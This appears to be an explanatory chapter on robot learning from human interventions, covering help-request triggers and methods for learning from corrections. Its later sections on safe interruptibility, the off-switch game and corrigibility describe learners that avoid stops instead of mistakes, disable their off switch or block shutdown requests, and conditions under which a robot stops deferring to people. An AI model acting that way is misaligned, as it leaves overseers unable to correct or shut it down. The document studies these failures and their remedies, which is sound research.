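Except for this gate, which learns partly from how well takeovers went, the triggers described so far don't account for whether the person can help. In the rule (p − q)L > c + V, they mostly estimate p, the chance of failure without help, and leave out q, the chance of failure with it. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained a tunnel-exploring robot to take both into account, using recordings from the earlier study of novice and experienced operators. The robot received a high reward for a request if it explored more ground after the operator helped. It received a penalty if help brought no progress, or if nobody helped and it made progress anyway. This training reduced unnecessary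 requests and made exploration more efficient, both in simulation and in a study with a physical robot. It helped novices without making experts perform worse.

Another approach is to judge the robot's progress with a model separate from its policy. *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) uses a large pretrained model to estimate how much of the task is done, from 0 to 1, based on camera images and the written instruction. The robot requests help if this estimate drops sharply, as when an object slips from the gripper, or stops rising for a while, as when the arm keeps missing a grasp. Because this check doesn't use the policy's confidence, it needs no retraining when the policy changes.

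On four simulated tasks, the gate's best *balanced accuracy* was at least 0.96. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: failed attempts in which the gate called for help, and successful attempts in which it did not. A call counts even if it comes too late to help, so the researchers also measured how early the gate called. It traded off accuracy and speed better than most of the alternatives. But a sharp drop in progress often means that something has already gone wrong, so this trigger is better suited to mistakes that are easy to fix, such as dropping a towel, than to ones that are not, such as dropping a glass.

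### UniIntervene++: choosing the help as well as the moment

UniIntervene++, the October 2026 system by Lin and colleagues, decides when to help the robot, how to help it and when to return control. Its learned agent chooses among the policy, the demonstrated path and the task-specific program, selecting the one with the highest estimated value based on the camera image and the results of its recent choices. When that option finishes or reaches its time limit, the agent chooses again. It returns control by selecting the policy.

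The agent also adjusts how long it withholds help when testing the policy. It lengthens these periods after the arm passes several tests in a row, and shortens them if the arm strays too far from the demonstrated path or a person has to interrupt it.

Lin and colleagues trained a real robot arm on five tasks, for 29 to 131 minutes each, then tested it 60 times per task. They compared the results with those of HIL-SERL, in which a person supplies the corrections.

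| Task | Success, UniIntervene++ | Success, HIL-SERL | Human control in training, UniIntervene++ | Human control in training, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a ring | 88.3% | 83.3% | 0.30% | 39.15% |
| Inserting a tube | 91.7% | 85.0% | 2.58% | 39.65% |
| Inserting a USB plug | 96.7% | 90.0% | 0.96% | 51.68% |
| Wiping a whiteboard | 86.7% | 85.0% | 0.01% | 63.11% |
| Folding a towel | 85.0% | 75.0% | 0.00% | 76.57% |

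UniIntervene++ automates most corrections but still relies on a person to decide when a human should take over. The agent has no option to request a human takeover, so someone has to notice a danger and interrupt. These interruptions happened mainly early in training. The human-control figures include the time people spent steering but not the time they spent watching.

Learned timing also contributed less than the help itself. When the researchers replaced the agent's choices with random ones at fixed probabilities, success fell from 88% to 75% on the ring task and from 85% to 80% on towel folding. Removing the task-specific program reduced success much more.

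### Errors the robot doesn't recognise

The main objection to robot-gated help is that a robot can't ask about an error it doesn't recognise. Networks trained on the same demonstrations can all make the same mistake, so their outputs agree even though they are wrong. In the cloth experiment, both of LazyDAgger's failures and three of SafeDAgger's eight occurred because the robot didn't request help when its action was very different from the person's.

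When people answered requests for help from the trained ring-threading policies, the arm succeeded in all 20 attempts with ThriftyDAgger, 17 with SafeDAgger and 11 with LazyDAgger. These methods use different triggers for requesting help, but their policies also differed, so the trigger may not explain the whole gap.

Defenders of robot-gated methods reply that people can't watch attentively for long. Zhang and Cho warned that constantly supplying actions soon exhausts a human driver. In Nkusi and colleagues' simulator, most drivers reacted late or not at all when a car that had made no mistakes until then headed for a barrier. But the people supervising Wang and colleagues' competent robot arm missed only 2.8% of its failures in an hour. The argument is therefore convincing when failures are rare or one person supervises several robots, but much less convincing when one person watches one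 arm that often fails.

People may watch less carefully when the robot can request help, so using both safeguards can be worse than relying on the person alone. Suppose an attentive person alone catches 90% of failures and the robot requests help before 80% of them. If the person stays just as attentive and catches 90% of the failures the robot misses, the two together miss 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%. If the person comes to rely on the requests and catches only 30% of the failures the robot misses, the two together miss 0.2 × 0.7 = 14%, more than the 10% the person would miss alone.

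Requests for help could also keep people alert. In Nkusi and colleagues' study, drivers whose car regularly handed back control trusted it less and intervened better than drivers whose car never did. But a robot will request help less often as it improves with training.

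## What can a robot learn from being corrected and from being left alone?

After a takeover, engineers have to choose what the robot should learn from each part of the recording. Suppose the cup arm logs ten time steps a second. At second 8, its gripper closes on the rim of a cup, and at second 10 the cup starts to tilt. The teacher takes over at second 12, rights the cup and returns control at second 15. The arm puts the cup on the shelf at second 20.

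| Part of the log | Possible lesson | Why the lesson may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds 12 to 15, under the teacher's control | A demonstration: copy these 30 actions | The teacher hesitated or steered badly |
| The last second or two before the takeover | A warning: avoid movements like these | The real mistake came earlier |
| The stretches that the teacher left alone | Approval: these movements were good enough | The teacher missed a fault or chose to wait |
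| The cup standing on the shelf | Success: repeat whatever led here | The attempt succeeded only because the teacher helped |

Reading silence as approval would be a mistake here, because the bad grip came four seconds before the teacher reacted.

HG-DAgger uses only the demonstration. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, give a counterexample showing why this may not be enough. In a version adapted to the cup arm, the arm can grip a cup by the handle or the rim, and the teacher takes over whenever it grips the rim. The arm learns to right a tilting cup exactly as the teacher does, so its copying error is zero. But because no takeover includes the choice of grip, the arm may keep gripping the rim, and the teacher would then have to step in every time.

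### Warnings before a takeover and approval without one

Spencer and colleagues' method, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), also uses the steps that the robot controlled. It trains a function Q(s, a) that gives each action a in state s a cost. Low values are therefore good, unlike with ordinary Q-values, and the robot always picks the cheapest action. The log supplies three kinds of constraint, where B is a fixed threshold:

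- Q(s, a) ≤ B for actions that the teacher left alone.
- Q(s, a) > B for the robot's last actions before a takeover.
- Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for the teacher's action a and every other action a′ in the same state.

The training loss grows with the size of each violation. For an action that the teacher left alone, the loss is max(0, Q(s, a) − B). If B is 0, a cost of 0.3 adds 0.3 to the loss and a cost of −0.2 adds nothing. Q only has to separate acceptable movements from unacceptable ones, not rank the acceptable ones. The first two constraints don't require the teacher to show a better action, so a robot can also learn from a person who only presses an emergency stop.

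Spencer and colleagues tested EIL on a one-tenth-scale car that had to take a sharp right turn. They marked the 15 steps before each takeover as bad. The car learned to avoid collisions consistently after 1,120 steps, of which the human expert drove 311. HG-DAgger needed only 560 steps, 223 of them driven by the expert, but the car weaved under its final policy. Its steering was about 60% jerkier than EIL's, measured by how fast the steering angle changed. The researchers attribute this to HG-DAgger learning largely from abrupt recoveries, while EIL also learned from the smooth driving that the expert had left alone.

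EIL assumes that the teacher takes over as soon as the robot's behaviour is no longer good enough, and the expert in the EIL experiment was told to intervene as consistently as possible. In a racing game, an automated teacher often gave very different scores to similar-looking situations, and both EIL and HG-DAgger learned quickly at first, then stopped improving. In another simulation, a moderately strict teacher worked best. A very strict one kept the car out of varied situations it could have learned from, and a very lenient one gave it too little help.

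Sirius, a system that Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022) describe in *Robot Learning on the Job*, divides the log in a similar way but uses it only for copying. Each step belongs to one of four classes: demonstrations, interventions, the robot's last actions before an intervention, and its other actions. The weight of a step in class c is

w = P\*(c) / P(c),

where P(c) is the share of the data that the class makes up and P\*(c) is the share that the engineers want it to have. They set P\* to 50% for interventions and to zero for the actions just before them. Demonstrations keep their original share, and the robot's other actions make up the rest.

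| Class | Share of an example log | Desired share | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Interventions | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Just before an intervention | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| Other robot actions | 65% | 30% | 0.46 |

A weight of zero means that the robot doesn't copy the action. Unlike EIL, Sirius doesn't teach the robot to avoid it.

Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on two simulated and two real tasks, such as fitting gears onto shafts, with a single operator supervising each task. They compared it with an earlier method that gave extra weight to interventions but didn't discard the actions before them. They report that after three rounds of practice and training, Sirius's success rates were 8% higher in simulation and 27% higher on real hardware. The real-robot result is less certain because they trained each method only once and tested it 32 times per task.

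On one simulated task, the researchers also tried deleting old data, keeping only 500 of more than 3,000 attempts and discarding those with the least intervention first. The policy did at least as well as it did with all the data. The undisturbed attempts were therefore the easiest to do without, perhaps because they resembled each other.

Sirius discards the two seconds before an intervention because that was roughly the operator's reaction time. In the cup log, it would discard seconds 10 to 12. The rim grip at second 8 came before that window, so it would count as ordinary robot data with a positive weight, and the arm would learn to repeat the mistake.

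### The timing of a takeover as a reward

A fixed window is unnecessary if reinforcement learning can trace a takeover back to its cause. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the robot a reward of −1 for the step just before an intervention and 0 for every other step. If the only takeover ahead is k steps away, the Q-value is −γᵏ. With γ = 0.99, the rim grip at second 8, 40 steps before the takeover, has a Q-value of −0.99⁴⁰ ≈ −0.67, while a handle grip that leads to no takeover has a value of 0. After enough attempts, the arm can learn to prefer the handle even though the teacher always reacts late.

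This method doesn't require the teacher to be good at the task. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copied the driver would learn to brake hard at the last moment instead of learning to avoid such situations.

Tests of this idea used simulated teachers of varying skill. They usually intervened when a separate value function scored their own action clearly higher than the robot's, so a teacher who was poor at acting could still be good at judging. In the table, 100 is the score of a reference expert.

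| Task and teacher's own score | RLIF, well-timed interventions | RLIF, random interventions | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating a pen, about 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Rotating a pen, about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walking, about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopping, about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

Robots far surpassed their weakest teachers when interventions were well timed. Random timing removed most of the advantage except in hopping, where results varied widely between runs. Performance also fell when the researchers made the teachers' judgement less accurate. A robot arm supervised by a real person learned in 20 minutes to fit a peg into a tight hole and succeeded in all its tests.

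RLIF therefore depends on the teacher stepping in when the robot is doing badly. If a cup falls while the teacher is looking away, the robot still gets a reward of 0, the highest possible. It may even learn to avoid interruptions rather than the mistakes that cause them.

Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, use the timing of takeovers to train a model that predicts whether the operator will be in control at the next step. They penalize the policy more as this probability rises, but keep the prediction out of the Q-values. The prediction describes an operator's habits, and including it would carry those habits into the robot's estimates for all the earlier steps.

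A robot hand with 16 joints learned five tasks, including picking up a Lego piece and opening a drawer. It succeeded in 85% to 100% of attempts, depending on the task, compared with 60% to 83% for a similar learner without a predictive model. By the end of drawer training, the operator controlled 1.8% of recent steps instead of 11.3%. The model predicted movements and rewards as well as takeovers, so this comparison doesn't show how much predicting takeovers helped. The single operator followed a fixed rule, stepping in only when the robot was about to drop the object or leave its workspace, which made the takeovers easier to predict than a less consistent teacher's would be.

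Another option is to leave the undisturbed steps unlabelled, as *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025) does. Its method extends PVP, one of the methods that Cai and colleagues compared with AIM. During a takeover, training pulls the Q-value of the person's action towards 1 and that of the robot's rejected action towards −1. For all steps, it also pulls Q(s, a) towards γ times the highest Q-value in the next state. An undisturbed action therefore gets its value from the state it leads to, and nobody has to decide whether the person approved of it by not intervening.

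With this method, a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot learned to avoid obstacles or follow a person within 15 minutes. Peng and colleagues assume that the person's actions are optimal, so a clumsy correction also gets a value of 1. Values spread backwards, so a movement that leads to a good takeover can also get a high value. Unlike RLIF, the rule therefore gives the robot little reason to avoid needing help.

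### Modelling why a person stays silent

A silent teacher may be satisfied, or may see a fault that isn't worth the trouble of correcting. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, include this in a formula for when people intervene. In a simplified version, where the teacher has one particular action in mind, it is

P(intervene) = Φ((Q_teacher − Q_expected − c) / σ).

Q_teacher is the Q-value of the teacher's action, Q_expected is that of the action the teacher expects from the robot, and c is the penalty for stepping in. Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution, and σ sets how gradually that probability changes.

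Suppose c is 0.3 and σ is 0.1. The teacher would lower the cup gently, which has a Q-value of 0.81, but expects the robot to let go, which has a Q-value of 0.2. The probability that the teacher intervenes is Φ(3.1), which is almost 1. If the teacher instead expects a slightly clumsy movement with a Q-value of 0.78, the probability is Φ(−2.7), or less than 1%. The robot can then infer from the teacher's silence only that the expected movement wasn't bad enough to justify the effort of intervening.

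The software can estimate these differences without a reward. The method assumes that the teacher's probability of choosing an action grows exponentially with its Q-value, so the difference between two Q-values equals the difference between the logarithms of the actions' probabilities. One neural network learns these probabilities and becomes the robot's policy. A second learns what the teacher expects the robot to do. Half the training loss measures how well the two networks predict whether the teacher intervened at each step. The other half measures how well the policy predicts the teacher's actions during takeovers.

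On a real robot arm, the method reached 80% success at fitting an eight-sided block through a hole after four rounds of three attempts each, while the rival methods barely improved. It also did well in simulation, but that test favoured it because the simulated teachers intervened according to the method's own formula.

A user study with ten people provides a better test of the formula. Participants first watched the arm make three attempts under its initial policy, which was trained by behavioural cloning on 120 demonstrations. In one part they supervised five attempts in a single batch, and in another, five rounds of two attempts, with retraining after each round. Nobody told them how often to intervene. Their intervention rate was roughly 30 to 40%, so a program that always predicted "no intervention" would be right 60 to 70% of the time. MILE's predictions were more accurate than both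 this baseline and an ordinary neural network trained on the earlier rounds.

MILE assumes that the teacher can accurately predict the robot's behaviour and reacts only to the current situation. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that people may wait for a recoverable failure, and they didn't test what happens when the teacher's expectations are wrong. If a teacher trusts the robot too much and doesn't intervene, MILE will treat the lack of intervention as evidence that the robot's movement was acceptable. The formula also leaves out V, so it can't account for a teacher who holds back to let the robot learn.

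### Judging corrections by their results

If the robot can tell whether it has completed the task, it doesn't have to rely on the teacher's approval. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that combines takeovers with a reward for success.

1. People record examples of success and failure, and a network learns to tell them apart from camera images. During training, this network gives the reward.
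2. An operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations, which go into a demonstration store.
3. The robot practises, and the operator takes over with a 3D mouse when needed. The operator's steps go into both the demonstration store and a second store for practice data, while the robot's own steps go only into the second.
4. Each training update draws half its examples from each store and adjusts the Q-values and the policy.

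Corrections appear often in training, but the robot doesn't have to copy them. The Q-values of both the corrections and the robot's undisturbed movements depend on whether success follows.

| Task | Training time | Success, behavioural cloning | Success, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Picking up and inserting a USB connector | 2.5 hours | 26% | 100% |
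| Fitting a car dashboard with two arms | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |
| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 hours | 8% | 100% |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 1 hour | 46% | 100% |

Across all the tasks, HIL-SERL averaged 100% success, compared with 49.7% for policies cloned from a similar amount of human data, and its average time per attempt was 5.4 seconds rather than 9.6. The Jenga result isn't evidence for live corrections, because the whip moves too fast for anyone to intervene and the robot learned from 30 demonstrations and its own practice. HIL-SERL is still a common baseline, for example in *ReF-HIL* (2026), but it doesn't get perfect scores in every set-up. It averaged about 84% on Lin and colleagues' five tasks.

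HIL-SERL works best when the operator makes specific corrections and otherwise lets the robot explore. Luo and colleagues warn against repeatedly giving long interventions that end in success, especially early on, because these make the Q-values too high and can destabilize training. This presumably happens because the robot is credited with successes that it can't yet achieve alone. A related problem arose in Sirius, where the operator rescued every attempt. The log therefore contained no failures, and a standard reinforcement learning method had trouble learning useful values from it.

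### Corrections for large robot models

Engineers have also used corrections to improve large pretrained robot models such as X-VLA. In RECAP, a 2025 method from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, a separate network estimates whether each short sequence of actions helped or hindered the task. The model learns to imitate sequences labelled good or bad, so engineers can later prompt it for good ones. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) mentions ConRFT, which combines behavioural cloning with Q-values, and HAPO, which uses interventions to steer a model away from unwanted motions.

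*ROVE* (2026), a study of humanoid robots from XPENG Robotics and several universities, uses the same kind of label. The judgement rests on the *advantage* of a sequence:

A = (rewards during the sequence) + (value at the end) − (value at the start).

Each time step gives a reward of −1, so from a state with a value of −60, the robot should finish in about 60 steps. If the value is −40 after a sequence of 16 steps, the advantage is −16 − 40 + 60 = 4, because the robot is four steps ahead of the first estimate. If the robot has fumbled and the value is −200, the advantage is −156. ROVE labels the 30% of sequences with the highest advantage "good".

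RECAP labels all corrections as positive, on the assumption that they are good. This is risky with a humanoid, because the operator has to match the posture of a robot that is already close to failure. The operator wears a headset and motion-capture equipment and controls the robot's whole body and both hands without feeling what the robot touches. Even skilled operators often hesitate or pull the hand back before they make progress. A robot trained on all of this as expert behaviour also learns to hesitate.

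ROVE therefore divides a takeover into an adaptation stage and a recovery stage. It adds a penalty of 500 to the training data at the end of the adaptation stage, so the states before the penalty get low values even if the operator later completes the task. ROVE also estimates values optimistically, by giving more weight to outcomes that were better than expected than to those that were worse. If a state leads equally often to returns of −40 and −200, the ordinary average is −120, but giving the better outcomes nine times the weight raises the estimate to −56. The robot then compares its actions with what a good recovery can achieve, rather than with the average of good and bad recoveries.

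Over three rounds of practice and correction, successes rose from 9 to 16 out of 20 attempts at wiping a whiteboard, and from 17 to 26 out of 30 attempts at putting bread in a toaster. ROVE had a higher average success rate than the researchers' versions of RECAP and HG-DAgger. Copying the corrections, as HG-DAgger does, gave worse results on both tasks than training only on the original demonstrations.

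ROVE still assumes that the takeovers contain some good recoveries and that someone can mark where they begin. If the mark is too early, the operator's fumbling counts as recovery, and the optimistic estimate can exaggerate its value. When the researchers moved the penalty to the start of the takeover, whiteboard successes fell from 13 to 10 in 20. The difference could be due to chance, but its direction fits their explanation.

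### When silence is not approval

Wang and colleagues' rates of missed and unnecessary corrections let us estimate how much silence reveals. Their incompetent robot was due to fail in 75% of attempts, and people missed 11.3% of these failures, or 8.5% of all attempts. People also left alone 98% of the attempts that were due to succeed, or 24.5% of all attempts. Of the attempts that nobody corrected, the share that failed was therefore

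8.5 / (8.5 + 24.5) = 26%.

For the competent robot, the same calculation gives about 1%. The teacher's silence is therefore least reliable early in training, when the robot fails most and has the most to learn.

People often step in late, so the period when they left the robot alone can include the original mistake. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) studied this in a driving simulator. After each takeover, the person rated how late it was, from 1 (the car had made a minor mistake) to 4 (the car had crashed or could no longer be saved).

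Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI) treats the rating as a threshold α and assumes that the person steps in when the total cost of the last w steps exceeds α. A stretch that led to a takeover rated 3 must have cost more than 3, while an undisturbed stretch from a drive with a threshold of 2 must have cost less than 2. If the threshold in the undisturbed drive was 4, the stretch could have cost up to 4, so the software doesn't compare the two. The method thus counts a lack of intervention as approval only to the extent that the person was paying attention.

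From many such comparisons, a network learns the cost c(s, a) of single actions. It estimates the probability that stretch i cost more than stretch j as

P(i > j) = e^(Cᵢ) / (e^(Cᵢ) + e^(Cⱼ)),

where Cᵢ and Cⱼ are the summed costs of the two stretches. If the sums are 3 and 1, the probability is about 88%. The comparisons alone gave poor results, so the researchers also added random changes to the person's actions and trained the network to give each altered action a cost equal to the size of the change. The policy then learns to copy the person's actions during takeovers and to keep its own costs low everywhere else.

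A test drive counted as a failure if the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

| Method | Highway, distance | Highway, failures | Roundabout, completed | Roundabout, failures | Intersection, completed | Intersection, failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LfDI | 928 | 34% | 72% | 24% | 51% | 40% |
| HG-DAgger | 510 | 85% | 61% | 36% | 52% | 45% |
| EIL | 130 | 100% | 61% | 30% | 48% | 44% |

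EIL's highway result shows that treating silence as approval can fail badly. Its car drove faster than those of the other methods in the table, and every test ended in failure. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to an overly optimistic cost function, which rated risky driving as acceptable because nobody had stopped the car in time. Extending the warning window didn't solve the problem, because marking all 30 steps before a takeover as bad also penalized harmless actions. But EIL did no worse than HG-DAgger at the roundabout, and all three methods performed similarly at the intersection, so the size of the problem depends on the task.

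Late corrections also harm methods that don't use the absence of a correction as feedback. In a separate test with a simulated humanoid and an automated expert, HG-DAgger learned from equal amounts of data with short, average or long delays before corrections. Its score fell from 4,165 with short delays to 3,714 with average delays and 3,343 with long ones, because late corrections show how to recover from a large error but not how to avoid it.

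LfDI requires people to judge how late they intervened. When the researchers replaced the person's own rating with the threshold they had asked the person to aim for, highway failures rose from 34% to 58%. Some of the delays were deliberate because, to imitate growing trust, the researchers raised this threshold as the car improved. Other delays arose naturally, when the person failed to react or waited to see whether the car would recover.

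A person can't rate how late a correction came if they never made one. The researchers partly solved this by adding drives that nobody supervised and automatically giving every crash the highest lateness rating. Without these drives, highway failures rose to 50%. Similarly, if a camera or touch sensor detected dropped cups, a robot arm that handles cups could count each drop as a failure even when the teacher said nothing.

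## Can stopping a robot teach it the wrong lesson?

A robot that loses reward whenever someone stops it can improve its score by avoiding the mistake or by finding another way to avoid being stopped. In RLIF, for example, the only reward signal is a penalty for interventions, so an arm trained to handle cups can get the highest possible total by never touching one, because nobody needs to stop it. Stops can also reduce a robot's reward without an explicit penalty, because an attempt that ends early never receives the reward for success.

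### Avoiding stops instead of mistakes

In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) produced this failure in a simulated lunar lander. An automatic supervisor stopped the craft when it descended too fast near the ground. A learner trained with RLIF avoided the stops by staying away from the ground altogether.

How much a learner can work out from being stopped depends on which actions the supervisor stops. If the supervisor stops every action that differs from the best one, only the best policy avoids all stops. If it stops only one bad action in one situation, many policies avoid being stopped, including useless ones. In most of the tests, the supervisor intervened when the Q-value of the learner's action was below that of the best action by more than a set amount. RLIF did well when this tolerance was small and worse as it grew.

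The proposed remedy, RIFT, starts from a policy that already contains some information about the task, for example from behavioural cloning. At each step, the learner pays a cost of

(chance of a stop) + ω × (distance from the original policy),

where the distance measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ, and ω sets how much that matters. A cup arm that refused to touch cups would avoid stops but pay heavily for abandoning what its demonstrations had taught it. RIFT outperformed RLIF in three simulated tasks, especially when the supervisor was lenient and the original policy was good. When the original policy contained nothing except what the stops had already taught it, RIFT barely changed its success rate of nearly 50%. Pronovost and colleagues used only programs as supervisors, so the results don't show how well the method handles people's stops.

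Another remedy is to keep a reward for the task and limit the penalty for interventions. *Res-HIL* (2026), a method for teaching robots dexterous manipulation, penalizes the last few steps before an intervention, with the largest penalty on the final step. It applies this penalty only to the first few interventions in an attempt and keeps it small compared with the reward for success. If success added 1 and each intervention subtracted 0.1, an attempt that succeeded after three interventions would still score 0.7. The method also penalizes failed attempts, so the robot can't score well by doing nothing.

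### The warehouse robot

Sometimes a robot should learn nothing from a stop. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or carry in a box from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so the trip earns nothing. An outdoor trip is then worth 0.5 on average, less than sorting, so the robot learns to stay indoors (leaving aside how long each job takes). This is the wrong lesson, because carrying boxes is still the more important job and the robot did it correctly.

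A learner is *safely interruptible* if its own policy still approaches the best policy for the task without interruptions, even when it is interrupted repeatedly. It should not learn to avoid or seek stops. To make this possible, Orseau and Armstrong treat a stop as a forced change in the robot's behaviour instead of as part of the task. During the stop, a separate rule, such as "stand still", determines the robot's actions.

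Whether the robot then ignores the stop depends on how it updates its Q-values. *Q-learning* moves an action's Q-value towards the reward received plus γ times the highest Q-value in the next state, whatever the robot does there. *Sarsa* moves it towards the reward received plus γ times the Q-value of the action the robot takes next, even if someone forced that action.

Suppose the robot has stepped outside, where carrying a box is worth 1 and a forced shutdown is worth 0. Ignoring discounting and later trips, the step outside has a value of 1 under Q-learning and 0.5 under Sarsa, so the Q-learning robot keeps fetching boxes and the Sarsa robot stays in. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible with a small change to its update, which then uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the forced one.

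The proof for Q-learning requires a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and a robot that never stops trying every action in every state. It also requires learning rates that shrink at a suitable pace, and a policy that gradually settles on the actions with the highest Q-values.

Because the robot must keep trying everything, the software has to ignore some presses of the stop button. If the button always worked outdoors, the robot might never find out what carrying a box is worth. The probability of obeying can still rise towards 1. Under one permitted schedule, it is 1 − 1/√n after n visits to a state, or 90% after 100 visits and 99% after 10,000. Ignoring even 1% of presses would be unacceptable for an arm moving towards someone's face. A robot that learns from camera images also hardly ever sees exactly the same state twice, so the theorem doesn't guarantee how a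 real robot will behave, though it helps engineers choose an update rule.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, tested the idea in small simulated worlds. In one, a supervisor could stop the learner on its way to a goal unless the learner first disabled its off switch. Q-learning and the modified Sarsa left the switch alone, although some runs of the modified Sarsa wavered late in training. Ordinary Sarsa learned to disable the switch, and so did an evolution strategy, which searches for the policy that collects the most reward.

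### When to ignore a stop and when to learn from it

The second world contained a bottle of whisky. Drinking it gave a small reward but made many of the learner's later moves random, so it had trouble reaching the goal. Q-learning and the modified Sarsa drank the whisky, while the two methods that had disabled the off switch avoided it. A learner that ignores changes to its actions will also ignore harmful ones. Langlois and Everitt point out that an algorithm can behave well in both worlds only if its designer can choose which changes to treat as interruptions and which to treat as consequences of the learner's own actions.

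A teacher's stop presents the same choice.

| Why the teacher stops the arm | What the arm should learn |
|---|---|
| A visitor reaches across the table | Nothing, because the movement was fine |
| The session is over | Nothing |
| The cup is tilting because the arm gripped its rim | To grip the handle instead |

The log looks the same in all three cases. RLIF would penalize the arm every time, and could teach it to avoid the table when visitors are around or to work badly near the end of a session. Q-learning with forced actions would ignore all three stops. The arm could still learn to avoid the rim from attempts in which cups broke, but not from the teacher's warning.

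If the teacher would have stopped even a robot with a perfect policy, the robot shouldn't learn from the stop. In the warehouse, even a perfect box carrier would have to come in from the rain. The software can't infer the reason from the stop alone, so the teacher has to supply it, perhaps with separate buttons for "pause" and "that was wrong".

The answer also depends on what the reward covers. Orseau and Armstrong assume the reward already describes the task correctly. If rain damages the robot and it can see the weather, its owner may want it to learn to stay inside on wet days. Engineers could include the damage in the reward and still have the robot ignore the shutdown itself when it learns.

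### The off-switch game

Safe interruptibility concerns how being stopped affects what a robot learns. A robot that plans ahead might also interfere with its off switch before anyone uses it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues argue in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) that a robot has reason to leave the switch alone if it is trying to benefit a person and is unsure what that person wants. In their model, the robot can act immediately, announce its plan and wait for a possible veto, or switch itself off.

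Suppose the cup arm is about to throw away a chipped cup. With probability 0.6, the owner wants it gone, and throwing it away is worth +10. With probability 0.4, the cup is a keepsake, and throwing it away is worth −10. Only the owner knows which is true.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Wait for a faultless owner | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

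Waiting is best because the owner vetoes the plan exactly when it would do harm. This works only if the veto depends on whether the plan is harmful. If stops came at random half the time, like power cuts, waiting would be worth only 1, and the arm would do better to act.

People also make mistakes. If the owner gives the wrong answer with probability e, whichever kind of cup it is, waiting is worth

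0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

Suppose the robot's plan is right with probability p, where p is at least one half, and the person misjudges it with probability e. Acting is worth 20p − 10 and waiting is worth 10p − 10e, so waiting is better when e < 1 − p. The robot should therefore defer only if the person errs less often than it would. If p is 0.6, for example, acting is worth 2, and waiting is worth more as long as e is below 0.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

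### Objections to the off-switch argument

A robot has less reason to defer as it becomes more confident. At p = 0.95, the person must err less than 5% of the time for deferring to be better. If people vetoed plans with the error rates of those who supervised Wang and colleagues' competent arm (9.8% unnecessary corrections and 2.8% missed ones), waiting would be better only if the arm succeeded in less than about 91% of attempts. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) describes a similar loss of deference when a robot becomes certain of what an imperfectly rational person prefers.

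Corrections that show the robot what to do are even less reliable. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that their supervisors' actions were better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the data.

A robot that has lost its reason to defer is dangerous if it is confidently wrong, though not if it does know better. Designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible, because it then couldn't choose useful plans. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that a robot's uncertainty should match how much it knows, which is difficult to arrange. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that a programming error, such as a reversed sign in the robot's model of the reward, can remove its reason to obey a shutdown command.

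*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) examines how the argument can also fail when the person and the robot see different things. If the arm's wrist camera shows a crack that the owner can't see, the arm may expect the owner to veto its action by mistake, which gives it a reason not to ask. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a robot unsure of its goal will still shut down when it should, under several conditions. These include that the robot knows what the person has observed and that the person never requests a needless shutdown, a condition real teachers clearly break.

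Finally, the game has only one decision, and the person's response is the robot's only new information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other ways to learn might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead rewards the robot directly for keeping its off switch working. It also proves that responding to human control and benefiting people are logically independent, so designers need to aim for both.

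### Tests in trained agents and robots

Simple rewards for obedience can backfire. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes a learner in a grid that must cross a tile where it sometimes receives a shutdown request. The grid also has a button that prevents these requests. Penalizing refusals gives the learner a reason to detour to the button, while rewarding acceptance gives it a reason to trigger requests on purpose.

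Hudson's solution lets the learner refuse a shutdown without penalty, but scores each action as if the learner had refused and adds a small bonus for accepting. Suppose going straight to the target is worth 10 if the learner refuses to shut down, the detour is worth 9, and the bonus is 0.1. Going straight then scores 10.1 if the learner accepts and 10 if it refuses, while detouring and accepting scores 9.1. The learner therefore has no reason to avoid the request.

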